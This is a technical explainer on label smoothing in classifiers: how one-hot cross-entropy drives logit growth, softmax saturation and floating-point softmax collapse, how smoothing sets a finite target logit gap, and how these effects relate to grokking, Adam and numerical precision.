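# Label smoothing, logit growth and softmax saturation: what smoothing prevents and what bias it adds

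## What are logits, softmax saturation and label smoothing?

Label smoothing is a technique for training classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Training labels normally put all the probability on one class. Label smoothing takes a small share of that probability, often a tenth, and spreads it evenly over all the classes. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image recognition, and researchers soon adopted it for speech recognition and machine translation.

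With the usual training loss, a classifier that already gets an example right can always lower its loss further by making its raw scores larger. Label smoothing addresses this.

### From scores to a loss

A classifier with K classes ends in a layer that produces K numbers, one for each class. These numbers are the logits. They can be of any size and either sign, and PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss*, the manual page for the standard loss function in a widely used machine-learning library, describes them as unnormalized. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

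$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes (cat, dog and horse) produces the logits 3, 1 and 0 for a picture of a cat. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8, so the probabilities are 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for horse. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would leave these probabilities unchanged. The useful quantity is therefore the logit gap, which is the correct class's logit minus a wrong class's logit. Here it is 2 for dog and 3 for horse.

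Training also needs a target. A one-hot label is a target with probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on every other, so (1, 0, 0) for the cat. Cross-entropy measures how far the model's probabilities p lie from the target q:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k$$

With a one-hot label, the loss includes only the correct class's term, so for the cat picture it is −log 0.844, or 0.170. The gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is p − q, the predicted probability minus the target probability. This is 0.844 − 1 = −0.156 for the cat logit, +0.114 for dog and +0.042 for horse. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so the next step raises the cat logit and lowers the other two.

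If all the logits are doubled, to 6, 2 and 0, the model's answer is still cat, and doubling the logits for every other picture would not change any answers either. But the probability of cat rises to 0.980, the loss falls to 0.021, and the gradient on the cat logit shrinks from −0.156 to −0.020. The loss would reach zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits produce.

### Overconfidence, saturation and softmax collapse

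In papers on this topic, "too confident" and "saturated" are loose terms for a model in any of three conditions, each of which can occur without the others.

A model's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to the class it picks. The model is overconfident if its average confidence on new data exceeds its accuracy, the share of predictions it gets right. Agreement between the two is called calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared LeNet, a small early image classifier, with a much deeper ResNet. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Overconfidence can't be diagnosed from one example or from the size of the logits alone. A model that averages 0.8 confidence but is right only 60% of the time is overconfident, while one that averages 0.98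 and is right 98% of the time is not.

Softmax saturates when it gives almost all the probability to the correct class. The gradient p − q is then close to zero for every logit, so the example contributes little to learning. (A confident wrong answer instead gives a gradient close to −1 on the correct logit, the largest possible size.) *Noisy Softmax* (2017) argues that individual examples that saturate early supply gradients too briefly to guide the network towards robust features. It adds noise to the correct class's logit, strong at first and weaker later, which delays saturation but doesn't rule it out.

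Softmax collapse, named in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025), is a rounding error in computer arithmetic. In exact arithmetic the one-hot loss is always above zero, but computers keep only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number well below 2⁻²³ (about 0.00000012) to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. If the logits in the cat example are multiplied by ten, to 30, 10 and 0, the dog's exponential is about two billionths of the cat's. The sum in the softmax then rounds to the cat's term alone, so the fraction becomes exactly 1 and the computed loss exactly 0.

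In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax collapse happens once the logit gap exceeds roughly 16. The threshold is about 7 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 36 in 64-bit, so greater precision delays the collapse but cannot prevent it if logits keep growing. A saturated example still has a small gradient, which can add up over many steps or matter with a larger step size. After softmax collapse, the gradient on the correct class's logit is exactly zero, though the wrong classes' logits can still receive tiny updates.

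### The smoothed target

Label smoothing leaves the model and the softmax alone and changes q. The new target keeps a share 1 − α of the one-hot label and spreads the remaining α evenly over all K classes, the correct one included:

$$q'_k = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha+\dfrac{\alpha}{K} & \text{for the correct class} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha}{K} & \text{for each other class} \end{cases}$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the smoothing strength; many papers write ε for it. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the nine others 0.01. For the three-class example the target is 0.933 for cat and 0.033 each for dog and horse. This is what it does to the loss as the logits grow:

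| Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Probability of cat | One-hot loss | Smoothed loss, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.844 | 0.170 | 0.337 |
| 6, 2, 0 | 0.980 | 0.021 | 0.354 |
| 30, 10, 0 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 1.667 |

The one-hot loss falls from row to row and the smoothed loss rises. The gradient of the smoothed loss is still p minus the target, but its sign changes. In the first row, the gradient for the cat logit is 0.844 − 0.933 = −0.090, so gradient descent raises the logit. In the second row, it is 0.980 − 0.933 = +0.046, so gradient descent lowers the logit. The smoothed loss of a single example is lowest at one finite logit gap, the target gap.

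Szegedy and colleagues also wrote the smoothed loss as a sum of two ordinary cross-entropies. With u for the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/K,

$$H(q',p) = (1-\alpha)\,H(q,p) + \alpha\,H(u,p)$$

The first term is the one-hot loss, slightly scaled down. The second contains the logarithm of every class's probability, including the wrong ones, and grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches zero. The loss in the last row of the table is so high because horse has a target of 0.033 but a predicted probability of about a ten-trillionth.

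Implementations of label smoothing spread α differently. In *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give the correct class 1 − α and divide α among the K − 1 wrong classes, so with ten classes and α = 0.1 the targets are 0.9 and 0.0111. They credit the idea to the Inception paper, but its formula divides α by K. PyTorch mixes the label with a uniform distribution over all K classes, and has smoothing off by default. Facebook's fairseq, a toolkit for translation and other sequence tasks, divided α by K in an older release, but the newer code in *Source code for fairseq.criterions.label_smoothed_cross_entropy* divides it by K − 1.

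A smoothing strength of s in the K − 1 version equals a strength of sK/(K − 1) in the original. With a thousand classes, 0.1 becomes 0.1001, which is a negligible difference. With two classes it becomes 0.2, so comparing smoothing strengths across experiments with few classes requires knowing which version each one used.

### Where the method came from

The concern behind label smoothing is much older than the method. In a 1985 report on training networks with hidden layers, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams pointed out that an output unit with a logistic activation, which squashes any input into the range from 0 to 1, cannot reach 0 or 1 without infinitely large weights. So where the desired outputs were 0 and 1, they typically trained towards 0.1 and 0.9. They used a squared-error loss and independent output units, so there was no softmax and no uniform distribution over classes, but they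 softened the targets because of the same concern.

Szegedy and colleagues developed their version while improving Inception, a family of convolutional image classifiers built at Google. They saw two problems with one-hot labels. A model that learns to give full probability to the correct label of every training example may overfit, meaning that it fits the training set without doing well on new images. One-hot labels also encourage large differences between the biggest logit and the rest, which, because the gradient is bounded between −1 and 1, "reduces the ability of the model to adapt". They offered this second point as an intuition about overconfidence. The paper reports error rates but no measurements of logits or gradients that would test it.

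The smoothed target was derived from a thought experiment about noisy labels, in which the true label is kept with probability 1 − α and otherwise replaced with one drawn uniformly at random from all K classes. The smoothed target is the average of the one-hot labels this procedure would produce. Because the random draw sometimes returns the true class, that class gets α/K in addition to 1 − α.

The first test was on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, with α = 0.1, so the target was 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. Top-1 error, the share of images for which the model's first choice is wrong, fell from 23.1% to 22.8%. Top-5 error, the share for which the right class is missing from the model's five best guesses, fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. The paper's text gives both gains as about 0.2 points, but its table shows 0.3 for top-1. On the 48,238 validation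 images, 0.3 points is about 145 more images classified correctly. The next change tested, which split a large convolution into smaller ones, cut top-1 error from 22.8% to 21.6%, four times as much. The paper reports a single error figure for each configuration, with no spread over repeated runs, so the result supports a small gain but doesn't establish its exact size.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) lists the same ImageNet figures beside early results from other fields. In English-to-German translation, smoothing raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, from 25.3 to 25.8. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct next word more probability, worsened from 4.67 to 4.92. This is unsurprising, because the training targets held some probability back from the correct word. On a speech recognition task,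 the word error rate fell from 8.9% to 7.0%, or 6.7% in another variant, a much larger improvement than on images.

Later image results show small gains or none. In experiments by He and colleagues, smoothing raised the top-1 accuracy of three ImageNet networks by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 points. In Müller and colleagues' own experiments, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7% for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and stayed at 80.9% for a later Inception network on ImageNet. The method has changed little since 2015, and *probly* (2026), a work on uncertainty-aware machine learning, gives the same formula over K classes and sets the strength to 0.1 for its benchmark.

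### Implicit bias, weight decay and grokking

Two models with nearly the same accuracy can learn quite different functions. A large network usually has many settings of its weights that classify every training example correctly, and the implicit bias of a loss and an optimizer is their tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on one-hot labels moves towards the maximum-margin solution, the boundary whose smallest distance to any training point is largest. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) shows that label smoothing, like other convex penalties on the logits, replaces this bias with one that pulls all training logits towards the same finite values.

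Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly towards zero at every training step. Logits usually grow because the weights grow, so weight decay also limits the logits. It does this by limiting the total size of the weights, whereas label smoothing acts on each example's logits separately.

Grokking is a rise in test accuracy that comes long after training accuracy has reached 100%. Researchers have seen it mostly on small algorithmic tasks such as addition modulo a prime number, and often only with weight decay. Prieto and colleagues attribute the failure to grok without weight decay to softmax collapse. On modular addition, their networks stopped improving on test data when the rounding errors began, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic.

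## Why do logits keep growing when the labels are one-hot?

Doubling the logits for the cat picture cut its loss from 0.170 to 0.021 and left the answer unchanged. The same is true of any example that a classifier already gets right. Write $g_k$ for the logit gap between the correct class y and a wrong class k. The one-hot loss of the example is then

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-g_k}\Big)$$

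Multiplying all the logits by a constant c multiplies every gap between the correct class's logit and another logit by c. If the classifier gets the example right, every gap is positive, so the loss falls towards zero as c rises but never reaches it. If the classifier gets the example wrong, at least one gap is negative, and the loss grows without limit as c rises. Errors on the training set therefore limit the scale of the logits. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, scaling up the logits always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum at any finite weights.

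Scaling up the last layer always enlarges the logits, and in many networks scaling up every layer enlarges them more. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by $c > 0$ multiplies the logits by $c^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. With three layers, making the weights 10% larger makes the logits 33% larger.

Prieto and colleagues call a weight change naive loss minimization if it lowers the training loss only by multiplying all the logits by the same constant above 1. On modular addition, they measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the actual updates, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After the networks had fit the training data, the similarity rose as high as 0.9 in the output layer. Networks with bias terms behaved much the same, although no theorem guarantees that larger weights lower their loss.

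### Logarithmic growth under gradient descent

The logits can grow without limit, but plain gradient descent raises them very slowly because the gradient shrinks as the gap g between the correct logit and the others grows. When g is large, the gradient is roughly $e^{-g}$. If the gap grows at that rate, then $dg/dt = e^{-g}$, which gives $g \approx \log t$ for large t. With these simplified constants, the gap is about 7 after a thousand steps and about 14 after a million. It would reach 16, where softmax collapse begins in 32-bit arithmetic, after about 9 million steps, and the 64-bit threshold of 36 after several quadrillion.

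Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear classifiers on data that a linear boundary can separate. For any starting point and any small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ points in the direction of the maximum-margin solution, and for almost all datasets the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded. The weights grow without bound while their direction converges. The result has the same form for several classes with the usual cross-entropy loss.

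The weights move toward the maximum-margin direction because each example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its gap grows. An example with a gap of 10 contributes about 150 times as much gradient as one with a gap of 15, and scaling up all the gaps makes the imbalance larger. After enough training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, which are the ones that determine the maximum-margin boundary.

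The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance between the current direction and the final one falls only as 1/log t. So the boundary can still be moving, and test accuracy improving, when the training loss is already tiny. Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5 and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The validation error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. A misclassified image adds more to the loss as the logits grow, even if the boundary is improving. The CIFAR-10 results agree with the theorem but fall outside its scope, because it covers deep networks only under strict conditions, such as training a single layer while the ReLU units no longer switch on or off.

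### Why normalized steps and Adam are faster

The growth is slow because the steps shrink with the gradient. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) prevented this by dividing each gradient by the current loss. On separable data with an exponential loss, scaled so that no input is longer than 1, the gradient's length lies between γ times the loss and the loss itself, where γ is the best achievable margin. The divided gradient's length therefore stays between γ and 1, however flat the loss becomes. With a step size of $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, the weights grow roughly as √t instead of log t, and the margin approaches its maximum at a rate of log t/√t instead of 1/log t.

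A network with 5,000 hidden units was also trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using steps divided by the gradient's length. Under ordinary gradient descent, the training loss stagnated once the gradients became small. With normalized steps it kept falling, and test error was 1.4%, compared with 1.91% for ordinary gradient descent, so fast growth in the weights is not harmful in itself.

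Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, also keeps the logits growing. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's recent gradient size, so the steps stay large as the gradients vanish. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that for a linear classifier the loss falls exponentially in the sum of the learning rates used so far. If the learning rate at step t is proportional to 1/√t, the smallest logit gap grows at least in proportion to √t. Adam maximizes the margin relative to the largest absolute weight, whereas gradient descent maximizes it relative to the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

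That proof leaves out the small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that Adam adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) include it in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. While the gradients are well above the constant, each weight moves by nearly a full step. Once they fall below it, Adam behaves like gradient descent and growth becomes logarithmic again. By the end of the fast phase, the weights have a norm of order log(1/10⁻⁸), which is about 18. If the learning rate shrinks as 1/√t, the number of steps in this phase is proportional to the square of that logarithm, or a few hundred times a factor that depends on the data and the step size. Gradient descent would need on the order of a hundred million steps to reach a similar norm.

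A residual probability of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a logit gap of about 18, just past the 32-bit collapse threshold of 16. With inputs of ordinary size, Adam at its default ε of 10⁻⁸ can therefore drive the logits to softmax collapse before its steps begin to shrink. Once they do, the decision boundary turns towards the Euclidean maximum margin, over a time that grows as a power of 1/ε. Depending on the data, this turn can raise or lower test accuracy, and Fan and Szepesvári connect it to grokking and to its reverse.

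Rounding can also stall plain gradient descent. When Prieto and colleagues used it to train models on modular addition, a growing share of the updates became too small to change the stored weights. Dividing each step by the gradient's norm kept training going, but only until softmax collapse stopped it.

### From a large gap to a zero gradient

Prieto and colleagues call the rounding behind softmax collapse an absorption error, because the correct class's term in the sum absorbs the much smaller terms of the wrong classes. Libraries such as PyTorch subtract the largest logit from all the logits before exponentiating. This prevents overflow but leaves the ratios between the terms unchanged, so the absorption still happens.

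The wrong classes' gradients stay nonzero because 32-bit arithmetic can represent very small numbers and rounds them away only when adding them to much larger ones. With two classes whose logits are 20 apart, the gradient on the correct logit rounds to 0 instead of about −0.000000002, while the gradient on the wrong logit is still +0.000000002.

### Experiments on addition modulo 113

Prieto and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers modulo 113. The dataset was all 12,769 pairs, with each number encoded as a one-hot vector. The main experiments used 40% of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network had two hidden layers of 200 units. They trained it with AdamW, a variant of Adam, without weight decay, using the whole training set at every step. At each epoch they counted the examples in softmax collapse, and they repeated the training with the softmax computed at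 different numerical precisions.

With 40% of the pairs, the network fit the training data but test accuracy never rose, even in 64-bit arithmetic. With more training data, test accuracy began to rise before softmax collapse stopped it. This happened earliest in 16-bit arithmetic and latest in 64-bit. Their explanation is that a smaller training set is easier to memorize, so the logits reach the threshold sooner, and with the smallest set they reach it before the network has learned anything general. When they encoded each number as a random binary vector of length 14, which makes memorizing harder, training and test accuracy rose together without any regularization.

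The timing could be a coincidence, so they also caused the failure deliberately. In a network that was on its way to generalizing, they multiplied the correct class's logit by zero at every step from epoch 6,000, which removes its gradient. Test accuracy stopped improving, while an untouched copy went on to generalize. This supports the claim that losing the correct-class gradient is enough to stop learning. The test is imprecise, though, because setting the logit to zero also changes the predicted probabilities and therefore the gradients for the wrong classes, which real softmax collapse leaves almost intact.

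### StableMax and ⊥Grad

Prieto and colleagues then built two methods, one to prevent the rounding error and one to prevent the logit growth behind it. StableMax replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$\text{StableMax}(z_i) = \frac{s(z_i)}{\sum_j s(z_j)}, \qquad s(z) = \begin{cases} z + 1 & \text{if } z \geq 0 \\[1ex] \dfrac{1}{1 - z} & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

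For the logits 30, 10 and 0, 32-bit softmax gives the first class a probability of exactly 1, while StableMax gives the three classes 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. With two classes and logits of +a and −a, softmax reaches the 32-bit threshold at a = 8, and StableMax reaches it at about a = 2,900.

With StableMax in place of softmax, networks of the same size generalized without weight decay on three standard grokking tasks, including modular addition. They trained on the same 40% of pairs, on which the softmax network had stayed at chance. Their weight norms rose substantially as they generalized, so grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink. Generalization still came late. With StableMax, the loss has no finite minimum, so the logits keep growing and the collapse is only delayed.

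⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad") changes the update instead of the loss. It removes from the gradient the part that lies along the current weights θ, and steps along the remainder:

$$\nabla_\perp L = \nabla L - \left(\frac{\theta^\top \nabla L}{\theta^\top \theta}\right)\theta$$

A small enough step in this direction still lowers the loss, but without relying on scaling up the weights. With ⊥Grad, a small transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, without a long period of memorization first. On modular addition, ⊥Grad also generalized sooner than the best of several weight-decay settings.

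The two results separate two effects of logit growth. Preventing the rounding error let networks that had not generalized do so after a delay, and preventing the scaling removed most of the delay. Both methods have drawbacks on other tasks. StableMax, for example, lowered accuracy by several points on ImageNet and in language modelling. Label smoothing also prevented softmax collapse on modular addition, but the network did not generalize fully.

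### Low precision as a cause of loss spikes

Long training runs with Adam and no weight decay sometimes show slingshots, which are sudden, repeated spikes in the training loss. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, trace them to the imbalance that softmax collapse leaves between the classes, whereas researchers had usually attributed them to the dynamics of the optimizer.

In exact arithmetic, the gradients on an example's logits add up to zero, so the average of the last layer's class weight vectors never moves. After softmax collapse, the correct class's gradient is zero and the sum is slightly positive. Every step then pushes the average weight vector away from the average feature vector, the features move away from the average weight vector, and both averages grow exponentially. At first this mostly shifts all the logits together. Eventually the features of a class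 spread out so far that some example's logit gap drops back below 16, and its correct-class gradient jumps from zero to about 10⁻⁷. Adam has by then adapted to gradients of around 10⁻⁹, so its next update is about 40 times larger than the one before, and the loss returns to the level of random guessing.

The proof assumes neural collapse, the late state of training in which each class's last-layer features shrink to nearly one point. The interventions are stronger evidence because they don't depend on that assumption. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, with everything else in 32-bit, removed the spikes. Subtracting the average from each example's logit gradients, which makes them sum to zero again, also removed the spikes. On CIFAR-10, spikes occurred in all 20 runs across four architectures. They did not occur in ResNet18, whose wrong-class probabilities fell too quickly for the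 feedback to build up.

These spikes suggest that softmax collapse doesn't always end learning. On division modulo 97, test accuracy rose with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Prieto and colleagues had suspected that slingshots help a network escape complete collapse, but did not establish how.

Outside these long runs on full batches, the effect is harder to see. When Liu and colleagues trained an image network on batches of 256, about half of the examples were in softmax collapse after a million steps. No spike appeared, because the other examples kept Adam's running averages from shrinking, but the logits still grew unusually fast. In a language model with 110 million parameters, about 4,000 of the 131,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, many of them in predictable strings such as "example.org". Computing that model's loss in 64-bit arithmetic raised its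 mean logit from 183 to 498. Liu and colleagues attribute this model's logit growth to the uneven frequency of words, an effect that low precision partly offset. Rounding errors can therefore speed up logit growth, but they are not its general cause.

### Logit scale and the length of the grokking delay

Grokking takes longer when the weights are larger, and many accounts attribute the delay to the weight norm, but larger weights also mean larger logits. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) separates weight norm from logit scale in small networks trained on modular addition. Truong rescaled the weights after each training step to hold their total norm at a chosen value, then divided the logits by a fixed temperature before the loss to change their scale without changing the norm.

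With modulus 59, raising the norm by 15% increased the median time to generalize 3.4 times, from 3,675 steps to 12,600. Keeping the larger norm but dividing the logits by 1.5 brought the time down to 4,700 steps. Truong estimates that restoring the original logit scale removed 83% of the extra time at modulus 59 and 89% at modulus 97. Dividing the logits hardly affected how soon the networks memorized the training data, which took 175 to 250 steps throughout, so it wasn't just speeding up training in general.

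Across twelve combinations of norm and temperature, logit scale alone accounted for 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking time, and adding the norm explained only 1 or 2% more. These figures overstate how tight the relation is. Two settings at modulus 59 had nearly the same logit scale, but the one at 23.9 took 3,675 steps to grok and the one at 23.2 took 4,600. Truong also measured the logit scale at the moment of grokking, so it is partly an outcome of the run. The temperature experiment is stronger evidence because it sets the scale directly.

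The result is also specific to cross-entropy. Squared error gives each output a finite target, which keeps the logits near that target, and with this loss the temperature had little effect on their scale. A larger norm still delayed grokking, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. In a small transformer, a higher temperature again shortened the delay, from about 16,100 steps to 3,500. But the transformer's baseline run had larger logits at grokking than the slow run and generalized far sooner, so the simple relation between logit scale and delay did not hold there.

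The results of Truong's check on numerical precision differed from those of Prieto and colleagues. With the norm 25% above its baseline, networks trained in 32-bit arithmetic generalized after about 25,000 steps, with 31% of the training examples in softmax collapse. Networks trained in 64-bit arithmetic at the same norm had not generalized after 60,000 steps.

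## Does label smoothing stop the growth and prevent saturation?

Label smoothing mostly stops the growth and prevents saturation on training examples, because when an example's logit gap exceeds its target, the gradient narrows it again. Szegedy and colleagues argued in words that if one logit became much larger than the rest, the wrong classes' probabilities would approach zero while their targets stayed above zero. The formula for the loss shows where the growth stops and how strongly the gradient pulls the gap back.

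### The penalty inside the smoothed loss

The logarithm of a softmax probability is the class's own logit minus a term that all the classes share. Substituting this into the smoothed loss and collecting terms gives

$$H(q',p) = H(q,p) + \alpha\Big(z_y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\Big)$$

where y is the correct class. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, prove the loss in this form. Smoothing leaves the one-hot loss intact and adds a penalty, which is α times the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the average logit.

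For the cat picture with logits 3, 1 and 0, the average logit is 1.33. The cat logit is 1.67 above that average, so the penalty is 0.1 × 1.67, or 0.167. Adding the one-hot loss of 0.170 gives 0.337, as in the earlier table. Doubling the logits cuts the one-hot loss by 0.149 but adds 0.167 to the penalty, so the total rises.

The same trade-off limits naive loss minimization, in which scaling up all the logits keeps lowering the one-hot loss. Scaling can lower that loss by at most its current value, but the penalty grows in proportion to the logits. For the cat picture, the smoothed loss is lowest when all three logits are about 1.37 times their original size.

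Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, show that any way of spreading α adds a penalty equal to α times the difference between the correct logit and a weighted average of the logits, where each class's weight is its share of α. But the loss on an example reaches its minimum at finite logits only if every class has a target above zero, which uniform spreading ensures. One of their variants gives all of α to the most probable wrong class. The other wrong classes then have targets of zero, so gradient descent keeps lowering their logits, as it does with one-hot labels.

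### The target gap

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, write the same loss in terms of the logit gaps:

$$L = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k \neq y} g_k + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-g_k}\Big)$$

The second term is the one-hot loss, which falls as the gaps widen. The first term rises with every gap. Differentiating with respect to one gap gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_k} = \frac{\alpha}{K} - p_k$$

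So widening a gap lowers the loss while that wrong class's probability is above α/K, and raises it afterwards. At the minimum every wrong class has probability α/K, which means that all the wrong logits are equal. The correct class has the remaining 1 − α + α/K. The target gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$g^* = \log\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K} = \log\Big(1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

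The loss is convex in the logits, so its only other minima come from adding the same number to every logit. Such a shift changes neither the softmax output nor the penalty, so smoothing determines the gaps between logits but not their overall level.

In the cat example, with three classes and α = 0.1, the target gap is log 28, or 3.33. Training widens the original gaps of 2 and 3, which are below the target, and narrows the doubled gaps of 4 and 6, which are above it.

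The target gap grows only logarithmically with the number of classes. At α = 0.1 it is 4.5 for 10 classes, 6.9 for 113, 9.1 for 1,000 and 13.0 for 50,000, about the vocabulary size of a small language model. It also depends only weakly on α, because for small α it is close to log(K/α), so making α ten times smaller adds only 2.3. Zhou and colleagues raised α steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 during training to counter the model's growing confidence. With 1,000 classes, this lowers the target gap from 9.1 to 8.3.

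He et al. derived the corresponding formula for the version that divides α among the K − 1 wrong classes, log((K − 1)(1 − α)/α). With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, both formulas give 9.1. With ten classes, this one gives 4.4 instead of 4.5, and with two classes it gives 2.2 instead of 2.9.

At the target gap, the smoothed loss reaches its minimum, which is the entropy of the smoothed target rather than zero. With α = 0.1, that is 0.50 for ten classes and 1.01 for a thousand. A training loss that levels off near this minimum means the model has fit its training set, so losses from smoothed and one-hot training aren't comparable.

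### Gradients beyond the target

The table shows the gradient on the correct logit, which is the predicted probability minus the target probability, for ten classes, α = 0.1 and equal wrong logits. Gradient descent raises the logit when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive.

| Logit gap | Probability of correct class | One-hot gradient | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
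| 2 | 0.451 | −0.549 | −0.459 |
| 4.51 | 0.910 | −0.090 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.978 | −0.022 | +0.068 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | −0.0004 | +0.0896 |
| 20 | 0.99999998 | −0.00000002 | +0.0900 |

As the logit gap grows, the one-hot gradient decays exponentially and keeps the same sign. The smoothed gradient reaches zero at the target gap, then changes sign and levels off at a magnitude of α(1 − 1/K), which is 0.09 here. At a gap of 10, it is more than 200 times the size of the one-hot gradient. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) describes the same reversal when the probability of the correct class is 0.91.

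If gradient descent with a step size of 1 acted directly on the logits, the logit gap would still be growing after a million steps with one-hot labels. With smoothed labels, it would come within 0.01 of its target in fewer than a hundred steps, because the remaining distance shrinks by about 9% per step near the target. A real network updates weights that all the examples share, so the gap settles more slowly and less exactly.

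With smoothing, the gradient reverses when an example overshoots its target. The large steps that keep logits growing under Adam with one-hot labels then bring the logits back faster.

A negative α sets a target that no probability can reach. With α = −0.05 and ten classes, the correct class's target is 1.045, so the gradient on the correct logit never gets closer to zero than −0.045, and the logit gaps grow at a steady rate instead of logarithmically. Struppek and colleagues used negative smoothing to protect face-recognition models from attacks that reconstruct the faces in the training data. They trained the first epochs without smoothing and then introduced the negative values gradually to avoid poor minima. On a dataset of 530 people, test accuracy was 91.5% with α = −0.05, 94.9% with one-hot labels and 97.4% with α = 0.1.

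A nonzero gradient on the logits also reaches the earlier layers. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025), a paper on splitting a network between a user's device and the cloud, gives a lower bound on the size of the gradient at a hidden layer. That gradient is the logit gradient multiplied by the matrix of derivatives that links the layer to the logits. As long as this matrix doesn't cancel the logit gradient, the hidden-layer gradient's length is at least the matrix's smallest nonzero singular value times the length of the logit gradient. As confidence grows, the length of the logit gradient tends to zero with one-hot labels but to a constant slightly above α with smoothing.

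The bound applies to examples far beyond the target. At the target, the smoothed gradient is exactly zero, so a perfectly fitted example contributes nothing more to training, like a saturated one. But moving the example off its target in either direction produces a gradient again, whereas under one-hot labels, widening an already large logit gap only makes the gradient smaller.

### Rounding errors at the target gap

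In 32-bit arithmetic, the threshold for softmax collapse is 24 log 2, or about 16.6. Computers round to the nearest number they can store, so a term added to 1 is lost only when it is no more than half the spacing between 1 and the next larger number, 2⁻²³. The figure of about 16 comes from using the full spacing. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) call the 16.6 threshold the precision cliff in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. The same calculation gives 7.6 in float16 and 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores fewer digits than float16 but covers a wider range of sizes.

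The figures in the next table are calculated from the target-gap formula and the 32-bit threshold, not measured. The last column gives the smoothing strength above which, at the target gap, adding a single wrong class's term to the correct class's term still changes the 32-bit sum.

| Classes | Target gap, α = 0.1 | Target gap, α = 0.001 | Smallest α for a target gap below 16.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
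| 10 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 0.0000006 |
| 113 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 0.000007 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 13.8 | 0.00006 |
| 50,000 | 13.0 | 17.7 | 0.003 |

On addition modulo 113, almost any smoothing puts the target gap below the point where softmax collapses in 32-bit arithmetic, but with 50,000 classes and α = 0.001, the target gap is above that point.

If software sums the wrong classes' exponentials before adding the correct one, collapse depends on the margin that Barron and colleagues measure, which is the correct logit minus the logarithm of that sum. At α = 0.1 the target margin is 2.3 for ten classes and 2.2 for any large number of classes, because the wrong classes together always have about a tenth of the probability. Both values are well below even the bfloat16 threshold. If software instead adds the wrong classes' exponentials one by one to the correct one, collapse depends on the gap between the correct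 logit and each wrong logit.

In low precision, the order of addition can therefore matter. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, each wrong class's term at the target gap is about 0.0001, relative to 1 for the correct class. In bfloat16, adding one such term to 1 leaves it unchanged, although all 999 together come to 0.11. Adding them one by one to the correct term would give a computed probability of exactly 1, when the true probability is 0.9.

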